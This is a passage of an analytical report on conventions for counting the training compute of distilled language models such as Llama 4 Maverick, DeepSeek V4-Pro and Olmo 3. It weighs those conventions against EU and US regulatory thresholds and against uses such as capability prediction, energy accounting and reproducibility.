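Whether Maverick exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's rules depends on whether its total includes the passes it shared with Behemoth. *The Llama 4 Herd* reports that the shared passes covered most of the data, so counting only the extra passes gives at most 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Counting all the scoring passes gives 1.5 × 10^25, above it. Splitting the shared passes evenly between the two models, which is an arbitrary choice, gives 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

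In practice the question may not arise for Maverick, because the licence for the Llama 4 models grants no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, according to Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, which reproduces much of Meta's model card. The licence does allow EU residents to use products that contain the models, so the restriction doesn't clearly settle whether the Act applies.

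V4-Pro is closer to the line. Its pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so about 3 × 10^23 more would reach it. Distillation from specialists takes 10N FLOP per token, so the final stage alone would have to process about 600 billion tokens to use that much compute. That seems unlikely, since it is nearly thirty times as many tokens as R1-Zero's rollouts contained. If DeepSeek had instead averaged the weights of eleven specialists, all of the specialists' reinforcement learning would count, and about 70 billion tokens per specialist would be enough to reach the line.

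A more basic problem is that 9.7 × 10^24 omits the part of attention that grows with text length. DeepSeek publishes enough of the architecture to estimate it. Each layer has 128 attention heads that work with 512 numbers per stored entry, which comes to 4 × 128 × 512, or about 262,000 FLOP per entry in a forward pass. To save work, DeepSeek compresses earlier text fourfold in 30 layers and 128-fold in the other 31, and keeps only the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. In a 4,000-token text, where training starts, an average token therefore meets about 640 entries in the first kind of layer and 144 in the second. Tripling the forward pass to include the backward pass gives:

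3 × 262,000 × (30 × 640 + 31 × 144) × 33 trillion = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

On this estimate, pretraining alone took about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts V4-Pro over the threshold. The extra term would be smaller if most documents were short, since DeepSeek stops tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same sequence. Still, V4-Pro would stay above the threshold unless tokens had, on average, fewer than about 500 earlier tokens from the same document to attend to. Other corrections are about as large as the gap to the threshold. For example, rounding in "49 billion" and "33 trillion" could move the 6ND figure by 2.5 × 10^23 in either direction.

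The two estimates differ by only 6%, and the European Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. DeepSeek could probably defend either figure, although only one triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

The same issue arises for the hypothetical student model at the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Its weight updates took 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Adding the compute used to generate text for it would bring the total to six times the threshold.

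The result is the same under every convention for the 32-billion-parameter R1 student and for Olmo 3. Every figure in the table is below the 10^26-operation threshold in the American state laws.

### Why lineage counts don't add up

Adding Maverick's and Scout's lineage counts overstates the compute Meta used for the Llama 4 models, because it counts Behemoth's training twice. If scoring for Scout took almost no extra compute, Scout's lineage count is 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the sum is 1.13 × 10^26, but the real total is about 6.1 × 10^25. The overcount grows with the number of students. Adding the lineage counts of R1's six students includes DeepSeek-V3's pretraining six times, so pretraining that took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP adds 2.0 × 10^25 to the sum.

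A shared-cost count avoids this because the shares of each teacher add up to one. If student i takes S_i FLOP of its own and a share w_i of a teacher that took T, then:

Σ (S_i + w_i × T) = Σ S_i + T

With equal shares, Maverick and Scout come to 3.1 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25, which add up to the correct total. If only the total for a set of models is needed, counting each computation once gives it without any shares.

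### Dividing one teacher among its uses

Life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental impact from manufacture to disposal, must routinely divide impacts that several products share. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), an assessment of the Moshi speech model, divides the impact of manufacturing chips among training runs according to how long each run used them. Other rules in the field include dividing the impact equally and assigning each product only the impact it adds.

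The 30-billion-parameter teacher from the first section took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scores 2 trillion tokens for student A and 6 trillion for student B, and processes 92 trillion for a public chat service. The table shows how much of the teacher's training compute, in FLOP, each rule assigns to each use.

| Rule | Student A | Student B | Public service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 9.0 × 10^23 | 9.0 × 10^23 | 9.0 × 10^23 |
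| Shares by use (tokens) | 5.4 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Marginal cost only | 0 | 0 | 2.7 × 10^24 |

If student A has 3 billion parameters, its own training and the scoring add 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP. Its total is 1.1 × 10^24, 2.1 × 10^23 or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, depending on the counting rule.

Equal shares are simple but easy to game, since releasing a few trivial students lowers the share assigned to each model. Shares by use require private records, and they count a token of small talk the same as a token used to train a student. The marginal rule assumes that the developer would have trained the teacher for the service anyway. Only the developer could know whether that is true, and even the developer may not be sure.

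All three also depend on what happens later. If the service closes after 2 trillion tokens, student A's share by use rises from 2% to 20%, long after A's release and with no change to A. If the service never launches, the marginal rule assigns zero to both students and leaves 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP unassigned, because cancelling either student wouldn't have avoided the teacher's training while the other still needed it. Assigning that compute to whichever student came first would make the result depend on their order, and averaging over both orders gives equal shares again.

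Behemoth shows how large this effect can be. In April 2025, Meta still planned to release it, so a forecast could reasonably have assigned nearly all of its training compute to future users and left Maverick at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If Lockwood is right that Meta abandoned the model, that compute is divided between only Maverick and Scout, which brings Maverick to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP if divided by tokens or 3.1 × 10^25 if divided equally. The opposite can happen with V4-Pro, because each new student would lower the share assigned to earlier ones. In October 2026, *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) reported experiments that used V4-Pro as a text teacher for other models.

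Environmental researchers deal with this by fixing the divisor in advance. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* spreads each chip's manufacturing emissions over an assumed four-year life. A regulator could likewise fix a student's share at release and never revise it. Fixing the divisor works for chips because Ai2 gains little by exaggerating their lifespan, but a developer near a legal threshold would gain a lot by predicting that its service would be very popular.

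### Which count suits which question

A weight-update count is the usual choice for predicting capability, because scaling laws relate a model's performance to the compute of its own training. It works poorly even for Scout and Maverick, which have the same number of active parameters and, by Meta's account, the same teacher. Scout's training took nearly twice as much compute, but Microsoft lists its base model at 50.3 on the MATH benchmark and Maverick's at 61.2. Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters, which a count based on active parameters ignores. A lineage count does no better, since it would predict a near tie. Newer methods cause similar errors. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4-Flash, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, beats the base version of V3.2 on most benchmarks, although V3.2 presumably took at least as much compute as V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.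 All of these counts are better for choosing which models to test than for replacing the tests.

A project count is the right way to measure a developer's resources, preferably in chip-hours or money, because FLOP understate the resources used by inefficient experiments. Final runs took only 17.8% of Ai2's H100-hours, within the range of roughly 10–23% that Denain and Wu found for three companies' spending. A project count may also be easier to audit than expected. In the Moshi project, 13% of runs accounted for nearly 90% of the compute, so an inspector could check those runs and estimate the rest. But a project count is misleading for companies that build on others' work. For example, the count for Olmo 3 excludes the compute used to develop Qwen3.

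**Estimating energy use.** The scope should again be the whole project, but FLOP are the wrong unit. Based on the figures in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 32B Think used about 98,000 kilowatt-hours, including data-centre overhead, for 18.7 billion training tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, that is about 15 times as much energy per FLOP as pretraining. The chips that generated rollouts drew about 600 watts each, close to what they draw in pretraining, while doing far less arithmetic. Ai2's whole project used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, of which the final runs used only 1.9. The marginal count is better, though, for deciding whether to train one more student, because the energy that trained the teacher has already been used.

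The right convention for comparing algorithmic efficiency depends on what the new method is supposed to replace. If two methods use the same existing teacher, a generation-inclusive count compares them fairly, provided that it includes any special preparation of the teacher. A claim that a method produces a good model from scratch needs a lineage count, since *Distillation Scaling Laws* found that distillation saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses.

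Olmo 3 is a borderline case. Ettinger and colleagues write that it comes close to Qwen3 32B after training on a sixth as many tokens, and the weight-update counts support that, at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Olmo 3 and 6.9 × 10^24 for Qwen3 32B. A lineage count gives Olmo 3 the larger total because it includes Qwen3's compute. Including all of that compute seems too harsh for a model that used Qwen3 partly as a grader, but Olmo 3 also trained on synthetic reasoning text, so some of its apparent efficiency probably came from other developers' compute.

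**Judging whether others could reproduce the model.** The useful figure is the lineage count minus the compute behind whatever is already available. For the R1 student, both Alibaba's base model and R1 are open, so another developer could generate similar examples and fine-tune the model with roughly 2 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP. The table's smallest figure for that model is about a thousand times higher. Maverick and V4-Pro are much harder to copy because Behemoth and V4-Pro's specialists are unreleased. Even for these models, the lineage count is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, since another teacher might work. *Stepwise-Querying* treats V4-Pro like a paid service, using only its visible answers and not its weights or probabilities. A closed model can therefore serve as a teacher until its owner cuts off access, so the compute needed to reproduce a model can change suddenly.

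### What the weights can confirm

An outsider who has only a model's weights can't fully check any cell in the table, because every total also depends on a token count. The files confirm the active parameter counts behind the first column. For V4-Pro, they also give the layers and attention heads, so an outsider can work out its FLOP per training token quite precisely.

Comparing the R1 student's weights with those of Alibaba's published base model would show that DeepSeek started from that model, and therefore that the base model's training compute belongs in the weight-update count. Maverick's files contain no comparable evidence about Behemoth's training.

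Olmo 3's data and training logs let an outsider check much more, but the published figures still conflict. Ettinger and colleagues say the 32B model's pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens, while *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* lists 6 trillion, which would raise the FLOP figure by 9%. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* also lists 95,900 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for 32B Think. The settings in Ettinger and colleagues' paper imply about 27,000 chip-hours for the original run and 140,000 with the extension.
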